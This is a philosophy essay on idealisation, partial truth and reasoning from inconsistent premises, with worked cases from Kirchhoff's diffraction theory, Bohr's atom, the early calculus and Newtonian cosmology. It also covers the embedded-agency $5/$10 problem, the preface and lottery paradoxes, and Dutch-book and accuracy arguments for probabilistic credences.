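Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017) that some idealisations are "felicitous falsehoods", which contribute to understanding as they stand. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. On Elgin's view, this falsehood helps scientists by drawing attention to features that real gases share with an ideal gas, and isn't just a substitute for a truth they would prefer to have.

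Angela Potochnik (2017) claims that scientists make little effort to remove their idealisations or control their influence. Luo and Chua (2026) quote her in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* as saying that "at least some idealizations are permanent", because scientists do not always want a more accurate description.

Luo and Chua reply that Potochnik is attacking the demand to justify a model by returning to a complete description of the real system, which nobody could do. Physicists instead check a model against a somewhat more realistic one, which has idealisations of its own. They learn from this where the first model works, without waiting for a final theory of everything.

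The ideal gas law gives the volume of carbon dioxide at room temperature and ordinary pressure to within about half a per cent. At 50 times that pressure, it overstates the volume by more than 40 per cent. Elgin may be right that the law helps people understand gases at either pressure, but someone filling a gas cylinder needs to know how large the error is. A falsehood can therefore help people understand something and still be too inaccurate to rely on.

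Some idealisations are harder to check. Physicists who study boiling often suppose that a liquid contains infinitely many particles, because their equations produce a perfectly sharp change only in that case, so they can't substitute a large finite number and keep the same mathematics. Saatsi replies that the laws governing the particles may still imply nearly the same behaviour for a large finite number. If so, the idealisation is indispensable to the calculation but not responsible for the prediction's success.

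Saatsi's general explanation is that a false model succeeds because it implies something less specific that is true. In his toy example, a model represents a system as four nodes, each connected to the other three. The real system has six nodes, but each also has three connections. Suppose the laws of nature make the predicted behaviour depend only on each node's having three connections, as long as there are fewer than eight nodes. Then the model predicts correctly despite being wrong about the number of nodes. Someone who knows why it works can use it for a system of six nodes and will know not to use it for a system of eight.

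This might seem to make it too easy to find truth in a false theory, since any false claim implies the less specific claim that either it or some true claim holds. Saatsi answers that real laws must connect the shared feature to the prediction. He thinks Ptolemy's circles upon circles fail this requirement, even though they predicted the positions of the planets well.

### Partial truth

Newton da Costa and Steven French have tried to define when a theory is partially true. As Vickers (2009) explains in *Can Partial Structures Accommodate Inconsistent Science?*, they divide objects, for each property, into those that have it, those that lack it, and those for which the matter is open. A claim is partially true if some way of settling all the open cases makes it true.

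Suppose a road has three bridges. Inspectors have found that two can carry a 40-tonne lorry, but they have not examined the third. "Every bridge on this road can carry the lorry" and "one of these bridges will collapse under the lorry" are both partially true, because the third bridge might or might not be strong enough. A haulier who knows only that the first claim is partially true has no good reason to send the lorry.

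Vickers considers the extreme case in which everything is open, so that a claim and its denial can both be partially true. He doesn't count this against the definition, since some descriptions leave much less open than others. But the haulier's description leaves open only the state of one bridge, which is the one she needs to know about. She would do better to estimate the probability that it will hold.

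Vickers mainly objects that philosophers must decide which assumptions make up a theory before they can represent it in this way, and that the important mistakes happen when they decide. For instance, da Costa and French apply their method to Bohr's atom, although some philosophers deny that Bohr's theory was inconsistent. Vickers thinks the method can represent inconsistent theories, but he isn't convinced that anyone learns much by using it. Saatsi adds that a formal match between a model and the world doesn't show that the match is responsible for the model's success.

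Newton's laws are also an awkward case for the definition. The observed orbit of Mercury contradicts them, so they cannot be true of everything already known, however the open questions are settled. They can be partially true only relative to a description that leaves Mercury out and ignores very small errors. Anyone who wants to rely on them would therefore have to know where they work before calling them partially true.

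### Kirchhoff's theory of diffraction

In 1882 Gustav Kirchhoff derived a formula for how light spreads after passing through an opening in an opaque screen. Saatsi and Vickers consider the formula the strongest single historical example against realism, because its assumptions are neither consistent nor approximately true.

Kirchhoff began with a mathematical theorem. To find a wave at some point, it is enough to know the wave's amplitude, and how fast the amplitude changes in the perpendicular direction, everywhere on a closed surface around that point. He chose a surface made up of the opening, the back of the screen and part of a very large sphere, and assumed that:

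1. The wave in the opening is the same as it would be without the screen.
2. Immediately behind the screen, the amplitude and its perpendicular rate of change are both zero.
3. The large sphere contributes nothing.

Only the opening is left, so the amplitude at a point P is

U(P) = −(iA/2λ) ∫ [exp(ik(r + s))/rs] × [cos(n, r) − cos(n, s)] dS

The integral adds up contributions from every small patch dS of the opening, at distance r from the light source and s from P. A is the strength of the source, λ is the wavelength and k is 2π/λ. The exponential gives each contribution's position in its cycle. The cosines are of angles measured from the perpendicular n, and they reduce the contribution of light that turns sharply. The brightness at P is the square of U's magnitude.

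This formula is extremely accurate if the opening is at least several wavelengths wide and both the source and P are several wavelengths away from it. These conditions are easy to meet with visible light, since a pinhole a tenth of a millimetre wide is about 200 wavelengths across.

The inconsistency is in the second assumption. Fixing either the amplitude or its rate of change on the whole surface already determines the wave, so Kirchhoff was not free to fix both. If both are zero on any stretch of the screen, the wave must be zero everywhere, and no light gets through. Henri Poincaré pointed out in 1892 that the formula, applied at the screen itself, also fails to return the values Kirchhoff assumed. Physicists still use the theory. Lecture notes from Michigan State University quote J. D. Jackson as saying that the standard diffraction calculations of classical optics all rest on this approximation,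 and as warning that it is inconsistent.

One way to look for the true part is to drop half of the second assumption. Dropping either half leaves a consistent theory, and Kirchhoff's formula is the average of the two theories' formulas. But Saatsi and Vickers report that in many circumstances Kirchhoff's formula is more accurate than either. In 1966 Marchand and Wolf derived exactly the same formula from consistent assumptions, but these describe a very different wave in the opening, with peaks and troughs caused by light scattering off the edges.

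Maxwell's equations also contradict Kirchhoff's first assumption. Geoffrey Brooker (2001) used them to calculate the wave in a long slit in a very thin, perfectly conducting screen. When the light's electric field points along the slit, the amplitude has large ripples across the opening, whereas Kirchhoff assumed it was constant. Yet the resulting pattern of light almost exactly matches the one Kirchhoff's formula predicts.

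The ripples affect the prediction so little because each is about one wavelength long. Ripples of length d act like a diffraction grating and send light off at an angle θ, where sin θ = λ/d and λ is the wavelength. If d equals λ, that angle is 90 degrees, so the extra light travels along the screen and not towards the observer. Ripples two wavelengths long would have sent light off at 30 degrees and spoiled the prediction, so Brooker concluded that we had been unusually lucky.

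Saatsi and Vickers think realists must give up the claim that true assumptions explain every novel success, but can still hold that such assumptions explain most. Realists can point out that physicists used a more accurate theory of light to discover why Kirchhoff's errors cancel. That explanation depends on how waves behave and gives no reason to expect similar luck in theories of atoms or genes. Saatsi and Vickers admit that it is hard to say in general in which subjects such luck is likely, and they are reluctant to assume that Kirchhoff's case is unique, since philosophers have studied only a handful of theories closely.

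Arnold Sommerfeld's theory of the hydrogen atom raises a similar problem. He used classical orbits to derive a formula that Paul Dirac's quantum theory later reproduced exactly, although electrons have no such orbits. Vickers (2020) argues in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge* that the two theories share enough of the relevant structure to explain Sommerfeld's success.

Realists could also try to attribute Kirchhoff's success to something true in his assumptions. If the ripples are one wavelength long, averaging the amplitude over each wavelength removes them, so his first assumption implies something less specific that is nearly true. Saatsi doesn't argue this way, and says that explanations of success in such cases can have a strong anti-realist flavour. Even if the reply works, it would not have helped anyone in 1882. The no-miracles argument would have encouraged Kirchhoff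 to believe that the wave in the opening was almost undisturbed, and he would have been wrong about what any instrument small enough to measure it there would show. He had better grounds for trusting his formula at the distances where people had tested it than for trusting the assumptions he had derived it from.

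## Whether an inconsistent theory can be used rationally

Kirchhoff's assumptions about light contradict one another, yet physicists still rely on his formula. In ordinary logic, this should be far worse than relying on a falsehood, because someone who starts from contradictory premises can derive any result. A surveyor who uses the flat-earth hypothesis gets only one figure for the length of a fence and can work out how wrong it is.

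### How a contradiction implies everything

Suppose a theory implies both that an electron is giving off light and that it is not. A physicist could then reason as follows:

1. The electron is giving off light, so either it is giving off light or she should sell her house today.
2. The electron is not giving off light.
3. Therefore she should sell her house today.

The first line is valid because an "either–or" claim needs only one true half. The last line uses disjunctive syllogism, the rule people use to conclude that the keys must be in the car because they are not in the house. She could have derived any other claim the same way, including that she should keep her house. Logicians call this explosion. The philosopher Carl Hempel concluded that an inconsistent theory implies every possible prediction and its opposite, and so gives no information about the world (quoted in Martínez Ordaz,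 2019, *Applications of Paraconsistent Tools in the Study of Tolerance Towards Contradictions*).

An inconsistent theory also has a probability of zero. Newton's laws, taken as exact, have a probability of zero or close to it too, but we can still ask what would happen if they were exactly true. Sprenger's account of statistical probabilities depends on suppositions of that kind. An inconsistent theory describes no possible situation to suppose. The probability of a prediction given the theory would be the probability of both together divided by the probability of the theory, and 0/0 is undefined.

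Some logicians respond by changing the logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* explains that in a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction does not imply every statement. One way to achieve this is to give up disjunctive syllogism, except under special conditions. Bueno (2017), in *Scientific Pluralism, Consistency Preservation, and Inconsistency Toleration*, objects that nobody had such a logic in the seventeenth century, so it cannot explain why the first users of the calculus did not infer arbitrary conclusions from its contradictions.

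### The early calculus

Vaihinger's example of a self-contradictory fiction was the way mathematicians found the slope of y = x² in early calculus. They increased x by a tiny amount o, which increased y by 2xo + o². They divided this change by o, as if o were not zero, and got 2x + o. They then dropped the o, as if it were zero, which left a slope of 2x.

The philosopher George Berkeley objected in *The Analyst* (1734) that anyone who drops the assumption that o is not zero must also drop everything derived from it, including the result of the division. He called these vanishing quantities "the ghosts of departed quantities". He didn't deny that the answers were correct, but suggested that mathematicians reached them because two errors cancelled out.

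A mathematician of the time still had good grounds for relying on the answer, because she could test it with ordinary numbers. At x = 3 the slope should be 6. If o is 0.1, the quotient is 6.1, and if o is 0.001, it is 6.001. The difference from 6 is always o, which she could make as small as she liked without setting it to zero. This is roughly what mathematicians now mean when they call 6 the limit of the quotient, and it involves no contradiction. Bueno points out that Newton based his proofs in the *Principia* on limits of this kind, and that Leibniz, who called infinitely small quantities useful fictions, published his rules for the calculus in 1684 without mentioning them.

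Since the same two assumptions also imply that 1 = 2, she had to know which steps were safe. She could treat o as nonzero until she had fully simplified the quotient and then drop it, but after that she could not divide by o again.

The physicist Paul Dirac openly stated a restriction of this sort when he introduced his delta function. He told physicists to use it only in simple expressions where no inconsistency could arise. The function is zero everywhere except at x = 0, yet the area under it is 1. No ordinary function has both properties, because a spike with no width has no area. A physicist can instead picture it as a rectangle of tiny width w and height 1/w. If she multiplies a smooth curve f(x) by this rectangle, the area under the result is almost exactly f(0), and the match improves as w shrinks. But if she squares the rectangle's height, the area becomes w × 1/w² = 1/w, which grows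 without limit as w shrinks. Bueno takes Dirac's simple expressions to be integrals, which are calculations of area like the first one.

### Bohr's atom

Ernest Rutherford proposed in 1911 that an atom consists of electrons around a tiny, heavy nucleus. According to classical electrodynamics, the theory of electricity, magnetism and light built on Maxwell's equations, a circling electron gives off light continuously, loses energy and spirals inwards. A hydrogen atom would collapse in about 16 trillionths of a second.

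Bohr (1913), in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, kept the orbits but made two new assumptions:

1. An electron has certain "stationary states", in which ordinary mechanics describes its orbit and it gives off no light.
2. When it passes from one state to another, it gives off light of a single frequency ν. The energy it loses is hν, where h is Planck's constant.

Bohr also needed a condition to pick out the stationary states. The modern form of this condition requires the electron's angular momentum to be a whole number n times h/2π. Bohr began with a condition on the energy, and *Chunk and permeate II* (Brown and Priest 2015) shows that the two conditions are equivalent.

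The energy levels follow in a few lines. Suppose an electron of mass m and charge e moves at speed v in a circle of radius r around a nucleus of charge Ze. The electrical attraction has to supply the force that keeps it in the circle. In the units Bohr used,

Ze²/r² = mv²/r

Combining this with mvr = nh/2π gives the radius:

r = n²h²/(4π²mZe²)

The electron's kinetic energy is Ze²/2r and its potential energy is −Ze²/r, so its total energy is

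E = −Ze²/2r = −2π²mZ²e⁴/(n²h²)

By the second assumption, an electron that falls from state n₁ to state n₂ gives off light of frequency

ν = (2π²mZ²e⁴/h³) × (1/n₂² − 1/n₁²)

For hydrogen, Z is 1. Falls of the electron to state 2 produce the visible lines, including a red one with a wavelength of about 656 nanometres. Bohr used measurements of the electron and of Planck's constant to calculate that the factor in front of the second bracket should be 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second. The value from the observed spectrum was 3.29 × 10¹⁵, and the measurements he used were uncertain enough to explain the difference.

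Helium allowed a more exact test. Williamina Fleming had discovered unexplained lines in the spectrum of the star Zeta Puppis. Astronomers at first attributed them to an unusual form of hydrogen, but Bohr attributed them to helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. Z is 2 for helium, so the factor should be four times as large as for hydrogen. According to the American Institute of Physics history *The spectrum of He+ as a proving ground for Bohr's model*, the spectroscopist Alfred Fowler replied that the measured ratio was about 4.0016.

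Bohr had treated the nucleus as infinitely heavy compared with the electron. In a real atom both move around their common centre of mass, so the formula needs mM/(m + M) in place of m, where m is the mass of the electron and M is the mass of the nucleus. This lowers the figure for hydrogen more than the one for helium, whose nucleus is about four times heavier. The predicted ratio becomes 4.00163, and Fowler accepted that it matched his data.

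This is strong evidence for the formula, of the kind McMullin described, because Bohr removed an idealisation and the prediction improved. But the mass of the nucleus had nothing to do with the conflict with electrodynamics, so correcting for it left that conflict unchanged.

Vickers, in *Theory Flexibility and Inconsistency in Science*, finds that philosophers have located this conflict in three places. Some point to the electron's mysterious jumps between states, and more point to the fact that the electron orbits without giving off light. Others point to the use of classical electrodynamics to describe light interacting with an atom that does not obey classical laws.

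The second conflict produces a contradiction only if Bohr's theory includes the classical law that accelerating charges always radiate. Thomas Bartelborth argued in 1989 that Bohr needed only the concept of electric charge and Coulomb's law of electrical attraction, and the derivation above uses nothing more from electrodynamics. But Brown and Priest point out that comparing the formula with a real spectrum requires more electrodynamics. A physicist measures the angle at which light leaves a diffraction grating, and in 1913 only classical electrodynamics could connect that angle with the light's frequency.

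### Keeping conflicting premises apart

Brown and Priest call their account of such reasoning "chunk and permeate". They first applied it to the calculus, in *Chunk and permeate, a paraconsistent inference strategy. Part I* (2004). It works like this:

1. Divide the premises into "chunks", each of which is consistent by itself.
2. Specify which conclusions may pass from one chunk to another.
3. Draw conclusions within each chunk by ordinary logic.
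4. Pass on the permitted conclusions, and repeat step 3 with these added.
5. Accept only what appears in one chosen chunk.

For the slope of y = x², the first chunk contains the assumption that o is not zero, which the mathematician uses to derive that the slope is 2x + o. Only this equation may pass to the second chunk, which contains the assumption that o is zero, and there she concludes that the slope is 2x. Because of this restriction, she can never combine the two assumptions.

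In Bohr's case, the first chunk contains his postulates and the second contains classical electrodynamics. The first yields a frequency of about 4.57 × 10¹⁴ per second for hydrogen's red line, and this result is allowed to pass into the second. There the physicist calculates that a grating with 600 lines per millimetre will diffract light of that frequency at about 23 degrees, so she should look for it at that angle. Her description of the electron's orbit has to stay in the first chunk, because if it passed into the second she could derive that the atom collapses.

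Brown and Priest show why we can't use the simpler rule of letting a conclusion pass whenever it is compatible with the chunk that receives it. In ordinary logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. The chunk in which o is zero therefore implies "if o is not zero, you should sell your house today". Nothing in the other chunk contradicts this sentence, so the rule would let it pass. Combined with that chunk's assumption that o is not zero, it would then imply that you should sell your house today.

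Someone therefore has to choose what may pass, and Brown (2017) concedes in *Paraconsistency, Pluralistic Models and Reasoning in Climate Science* that no formal test identifies the right choice. He chooses by looking at which inferences scientists drew and which they refused to draw. This may describe their reasoning accurately, but it doesn't show that the reasoning was justified.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* raises a related objection. To believe a conclusion, a person should believe all the premises behind it equally, and so should eventually be able to give an argument that uses them all together. If so, chunk and permeate explains how people discover results but not what justifies them.

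That seems too demanding, because people can be entitled to rely on premises they don't believe. Mary relies on Newton's second law because she has good grounds for thinking its error is small. Someone using the calculus knows that dropping o at the end changes the quotient by only o. But the objection is right that the division into chunks can't itself provide such grounds.

Bohr had some grounds of this kind. In state n, hydrogen's electron circles the nucleus 4π²me⁴/(n³h³) times a second, and by classical electrodynamics it should give off light of that frequency. Bohr's formula gives three times the classical frequency for the starting state when the electron falls from state 2 to state 1, but only 1.5 per cent more when it falls from state 100 to state 99. The two theories give nearly the same frequencies for very large orbits, and Bohr used this agreement in his 1913 paper. So he had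 a reason for trusting classical electrodynamics in the laboratory but not inside the atom.

### Newtonian cosmology

Norton thinks scientists should use their knowledge of the subject, rather than a special logic, to decide which inferences to trust. In *A Paradox in Newtonian Gravitation Theory II* (2002), he discusses Newton's law of gravity in an infinite universe filled evenly with matter.

Suppose an astronomer wants to know the total force on a star in this universe. She divides the matter around it into thin shells of equal thickness, then cuts each shell into a left half and a right half. A shell ten times as far away contains a hundred times as much matter, but each kilogram of it pulls a hundredth as strongly. Every half-shell therefore pulls with the same force, F.

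If she adds the two halves of each shell together, they cancel, and the total force is zero. But she could count the first right half, then pair the second right half with the first left half, the third right half with the second left half, and so on. Each pair cancels, which leaves a force of F to the right. She has counted every half-shell exactly once in both calculations. If she counted a million right halves before she started pairing, she would get a million times F.

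A cosmologist can still get useful results from this theory. One way to add up the forces is to choose a centre, C, and divide the universe into shells around it. A galaxy then accelerates towards C at

(4/3)πGρ × its distance from C

where G is the gravitational constant and ρ is the density of matter. A different centre gives a different acceleration. But suppose she wants to know how the distance between two galaxies will change. She subtracts one acceleration from the other, and C drops out. The galaxies accelerate towards each other at (4/3)πGρ times the distance between them, whichever centre she chose. In 1934 Edward Milne and William McCrea used Newtonian reasoning to derive equations for an expanding universe that match those of general relativity when the matter exerts no pressure.

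The astronomer can trust the second result because observers measure how galaxies move relative to one another, and no measurement depends on C. She learns this from physics, not logic. Norton suggests that a successful but inconsistent theory is probably close to a consistent one, so scientists should rely on the conclusions that the consistent theory is likely to share, even if they can't yet say what that theory is. This worked well for Newtonian cosmology, because the consistent formulation that David Malament gave in 1995 preserves the relative accelerations.

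Before the consistent theory exists, though, it can be hard to guess which parts of the inconsistent one it will keep. Quantum mechanics later reproduced Bohr's energy levels for hydrogen but not his definite orbits. It also gives the electron in the lowest state an orbital angular momentum of zero, where Bohr's condition gives h/2π. A physicist in 1913 who relied on all of these equally would have been right only about the energies. She had better evidence for the energies, because the spectra tested only them.

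### Whether these theories were really inconsistent

In *Understanding Inconsistent Science*, Vickers (2013) examines eight supposedly inconsistent theories and argues that most of them look inconsistent only when philosophers reconstruct them in ways that depart too far from the history. In a review of the book titled *Peter Vickers*, Brown (2015) takes him to deny that any of the cases is a real inconsistency. But Bueno quotes a passage in which Vickers accepts that there were significant inconsistencies in later versions of Bohr's theory and in Newtonian cosmology, and to a lesser extent in the early calculus and Kirchhoff's theory.

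The denial of inconsistency is convincing for Bohr's 1913 model of the atom. Bueno argues that Bohr limited where classical electrodynamics applied rather than contradicting it. If the classical law of radiation does not cover stationary states, nobody can use it to derive that an electron in such a state radiates. Bohr did say that his assumptions conflicted with ordinary electrodynamics, but he proposed them as a replacement for it inside the atom. Bueno warns that such limits can be arbitrary if scientists impose them only to avoid a contradiction. Bueno also warns that they don't help when physicists need both theories, for example to work out how quantum particles behave in very strong gravity.

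The calculus is harder to defend in this way because the two assumptions concern the same quantity in the same derivation, which is why Bueno considers it his strongest case. Its users could avoid the contradiction only by using a different argument, such as the argument from limits. In Newtonian cosmology, the contradiction depends on assuming that the infinitely many forces have a single total. A user who gives up that assumption has a theory that leaves the total force undetermined but avoids the contradiction.

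Vickers has since argued that it matters little whether a theory deserves to be called inconsistent. He thinks philosophers should identify the conflicting claims, then ask whether anyone believed them and how people reasoned with them. In Bohr's case, he says, physicists who took the quantum assumptions seriously came to regard classical electrodynamics as an approximation to a theory nobody had yet found. They were therefore suspicious of anything they derived from it and would have retraced their steps if they had reached a contradiction, so they were never in danger of going on to derive every claim whatsoever.

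Brown replies that the main puzzle is how physicists reached reliable conclusions from conflicting premises, whether or not they believed them. He is right that disbelieving a premise doesn't make it safe to use. Stopping only when a contradiction appears isn't enough either. As Brown and Priest observe, a collapsing hydrogen atom is not self-contradictory. A physicist who applied the classical law to Bohr's electron would get a consistent prediction that is completely wrong.

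Vickers also discusses a case in which physicists knowingly use claims that cannot all be true. Mathias Frisch argued in 2005 that classical electrodynamics is inconsistent. The usual formula for the force on a charged particle leaves out the effect of the particle's own field. But Maxwell's equations imply that an accelerating charged particle radiates energy. If energy is conserved, the particle must lose some, which the formula doesn't allow for. Frisch's critics replied that the correct formula includes the missing effect. Vickers thinks both sides had a point, because physicists constantly use the usual formula without believing it, and can hardly ever use the critics' formula even though they have good reason to believe it.

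The size of the error explains why they can. A slow electron circling in a magnetic field of 1 tesla loses roughly one part in 70 billion of its energy on each turn. An engineer who ignores this loss for a few turns makes a smaller error than Mary does with Newton's laws. But in the Large Electron–Positron Collider, electrons at an energy of 100 billion electronvolts lost nearly 3 per cent on every turn, and the engineers had to keep replacing the lost energy. The premises contradict one another in both cases, but the contradiction affects what anyone should do only in the collider.

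### Reasoning about acts that will not happen

An agent whose beliefs are consistent may still have to reason from contradictory premises when she makes a decision. To compare two acts, she has to suppose in turn that she performs each of them, but she will perform only one. If she knows which, the other supposition contradicts what she knows.

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe what can go wrong in *Embedded Agency* (2019), which concerns agents that are part of the world they reason about. A computer program can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it knows its own code. It looks for a proof that it gets more money if it takes the $5 than if it takes the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This looks foolproof, since the $10 bill is worth more. But let S be the sentence "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing",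 and consider this argument:

1. Suppose there is a proof of S that the program can find.
2. Then the program will find a proof that the $5 is better, and will take the $5.
3. It will get $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It will not take the $10, so the second half of S is also true, because in ordinary logic "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false.
5. So if S has such a proof, S is true.

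Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a formal system of the usual kind can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. A version of his theorem also holds for proofs of limited length. So if the program searches for long enough, it will find a proof of S and take the $5. The proof contains no logical mistake, and S is true, but only because the program never takes the $10.

Probabilities don't solve the problem by themselves. A program that is certain it will take the $5 assigns a probability of zero to taking the $10. To calculate how much money to expect given that it takes the $10, it has to divide zero by zero.

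One repair is to make the program act at random now and then. If it picks the $5 bill one time in a hundred and the $10 bill otherwise, both probabilities are above zero and it can learn what each act yields. This costs it only 5 cents per choice on average. But a self-driving car shouldn't drive off a bridge even one time in a million to keep its estimates well defined. The results can also mislead an agent, since doing something by accident may have different effects from doing it on purpose.

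Another repair adds a rule that if the program ever proves it will not perform an act, it performs that act immediately. A proof that it won't take the $10 would then make its own conclusion false, so if the program's proofs are reliable, it will never find one. The rule also blocks step 2 of the argument, because the program cannot rule out finding such a proof and then taking the $10. To rule this out, it would have to prove that its own reasoning is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot do so. But the rule applies only to proofs, so a program that is merely 99.99 per cent sure it won't take the $10 could still have absurd expectations about what would happen if it did.

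A third approach changes what the program supposes. A woman who is certain she will never rob a bank can still work out that she would probably go to prison if she did. She sets aside what she knows about her honesty and keeps what she knows about the police. The program could likewise set aside its code, suppose that it takes the $10, and keep the fact that whoever takes the $10 gets $10. As in chunk and permeate, it would carry only some of its information into the supposition.

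It is easy to say which knowledge to keep when the choice is between two bills on a table, but harder when an identical copy of the program is making the same choice in another room and the two payoffs depend on both choices. If the program keeps its beliefs about the copy unchanged while supposing that it takes the $10, it is supposing that the same code gives two different answers to the same question, which is another contradiction. If it also changes those beliefs, it needs to know what else depends on its code and would have to change. Demski and Garrabrant think the general question of how an agent should make such suppositions is unsolved.

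## What inconsistent beliefs and probabilities cost

People can also end up with inconsistent beliefs by being honest about their mistakes. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes every claim in his new book. Readers have found errors in his earlier books, so he also believes this one contains at least one error and admits it in the preface. He knows his beliefs can't all be true, yet he has good grounds for each.

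Suppose the book makes 100 independent claims and the author has a credence of 0.99 in each. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the book more likely than not contains an error. He would need 459 such claims to be 99 per cent confident of an error. If the claims aren't independent, about 100 can be enough. Easwaran (2015) points out in *Dr. Truthlove* that someone can have a credence above 0.99 in each of 100 claims and also above 0.99 that one of them is false.

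The lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961, has this second structure. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.99 chance of losing. Anyone who believes that each ticket will lose, and also that one will win, has inconsistent beliefs. People could avoid the inconsistency by believing only that each ticket will very probably lose. That solution is harder to accept for the author, who has checked each of his claims, because if a credence of 0.99 isn't enough for belief, people believe very little of what they read in books.

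Makinson concludes that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole set isn't, so the author must change some of them to make the set rational. Makinson calls this implication "perhaps unwelcome". The author has no reason to drop one claim in the book rather than another, and if he drops the claim in the preface, he ignores what he has learned from his earlier mistakes.

### Inconsistent beliefs that nobody can improve on

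Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson found a reason to think that the author may keep all his beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out the argument. Suppose a person scores R points for each true belief, loses W points for each false one, and scores nothing when she suspends judgement. If her credence in a claim is p, believing it has an expected score of

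pR − (1 − p)W

This is positive when p is more than W/(R + W). If a true belief earns 1 point and a false one loses 9, she should believe any proposition to which she gives a credence above 0.9.

With those scores, someone who believes of each of the 100 tickets that it will lose is right 99 times and wrong once, so she scores 99 − 9 = 90 whichever ticket wins. If she makes her beliefs consistent by suspending judgement about ticket 7, she scores 99 if ticket 7 wins and 98 − 9 = 89 if any other ticket wins. So the inconsistent beliefs score higher in 99 cases out of 100.

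No other set of beliefs does better in every case. If one did, it would have a higher expected score whatever the probabilities. But when every ticket has an equal chance of winning, each of her beliefs has a positive expected score and no belief she could add would raise the total, so no other set has a higher expected score.

This argument doesn't excuse every inconsistency. If someone believes a claim and its negation, one belief is true and the other false, so she scores 1 − 9 = −8 and would do better to believe neither. The same applies to any set of nine or fewer claims that can't all be true, since at most eight are true and at least one is false. Easwaran and Fitelson therefore permit inconsistency only when it takes many claims together to produce it. Easwaran also admits that, under this scoring, consistency and evidence matter only as means to true beliefs. A philosopher who thinks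 consistency matters for its own sake could reject the scoring.

### Relying on claims singly and together

Suppose the author's book is a guide to 100 desert wells, and each claim is that a particular well has water. A hiker who needs one well has a 1 per cent risk of finding it dry. If she needs ten, the chance that all of them have water is about 90 per cent. For an expedition that needs all 100, the chance is 37 per cent, so its leader should carry spare water even if he believes every claim about the wells. The author's publisher can rely on the claim in the preface when setting aside money for a corrected edition.

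The leader would be wrong to reason from "this well has water, and so does that one" to "all the wells have water". In ordinary logic, people can always combine two premises they accept into one. *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson 2012) treats this rule as "lossy" when the premises are uncertain. The laws of probability limit the loss. A claim's uncertainty is one minus its probability, and the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is never greater than the sum of its premises' uncertainties. A plan that depends on ten of the claims therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of success, even if the claims aren't independent.

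The same limit explains why the author's inconsistent beliefs don't oblige him to believe everything. Deriving an absurd conclusion from the contradiction would require all 100 claims and the one in the preface. Their uncertainties add up to 100 × 0.01 + 0.37 = 1.37. Since this is more than 1, the argument gives him no reason to believe its conclusion. He can keep a rough count of how many uncertain premises he has used, so he doesn't need a special logic.

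### Credences that guarantee a loss

Credences can also be incoherent. Suppose a farmer has a credence of 0.6 that the summer will be wetter than average and 0.6 that it won't, when the two should add up to 1. If she pays 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the summer is wetter than average, and another 60 cents for one that returns a dollar if it isn't, she will spend $1.20 and get back $1 either way.

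Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti saw that this happens with any incoherent credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the theorem that if someone's credences break the laws of probability, there is a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that are each fair by her own credences but together guarantee her a loss. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that no Dutch book exists for someone whose credences obey those laws.

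We need further premises to conclude that incoherence is irrational, and *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) identifies two. The first is that a person with credence p in a claim should pay p dollars for a bet that returns a dollar if the claim is true. The second, the Package Principle, is that she should pay as much for a set of bets as the total she should pay for them separately. The farmer could reject the second premise. After buying the first bet, she might notice that buying the second bet would only guarantee a loss, and refuse it without changing either credence.

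The farmer could lose money without anyone trying to exploit her, even if, as critics add, most people never meet a cunning bookmaker and those who do can decline to bet. Suppose one insurer charges $55 for a policy that pays $100 if the summer is wet, and another charges $55 for one that pays $100 if it isn't. These are ordinary prices for an event with an even chance, since insurers have costs to cover. If she considers each policy by itself, she will buy both and pay $110 to receive $100 whatever the weather. She can avoid the loss by considering them together, but she might buy them months apart.

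Alan Hájek noticed that incoherence also makes sure gains possible. The farmer considers 60 cents a fair price for selling each of these bets as well as for buying it, so she would gain 20 cents for certain if someone bought both from her. Hájek repairs the argument by supposing that people accept bets that are better than fair as well as bets that are exactly fair. Coherent people can then make sure gains too, for example by buying both bets at 40 cents each, but only incoherent people will accept a sure loss.

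*Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) rejects all arguments that judge credences by the choices they lead to. Other philosophers have looked for an argument that doesn't mention choices.

### Credences that are needlessly inaccurate

The Brier penalty measures how inaccurate a credence is. It is the square of the difference between the credence and 1 if the claim is true, or between the credence and 0 if it is false. If the summer is wet, the farmer's two credences have a total penalty of

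(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52

If the summer isn't wet, the total is the same. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. So the farmer can know, without learning anything about the weather, that 0.5 and 0.5 are more accurate than the credences she has. Under the Brier penalty, for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that are more accurate however things turn out, and no coherent credences can be beaten this way. Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, used results of this kind to argue that rational credences obey the laws of probability.

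The argument depends on squaring the errors. Without squaring, the farmer's total error is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and the total for 0.5 and 0.5 is also 1. Supporters can reply that unsquared errors reward exaggeration. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in a claim would minimise her expected unsquared error by reporting complete certainty, whereas she would minimise her expected Brier penalty by reporting 0.7.

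Easwaran and Fitelson raised a different objection, which Pettigrew (2012) illustrates with numbers in *Roundtable on Coherence*. Suppose exactly one of three suspects is guilty, and a detective has a credence of 0.1 in the guilt of each. Her evidence requires her credence in the first suspect's guilt to be no higher than 0.1. Every set of credences that would make her more accurate whichever suspect is guilty includes a credence above 0.1 in the first suspect's guilt, so she could adopt one only by ignoring her evidence.

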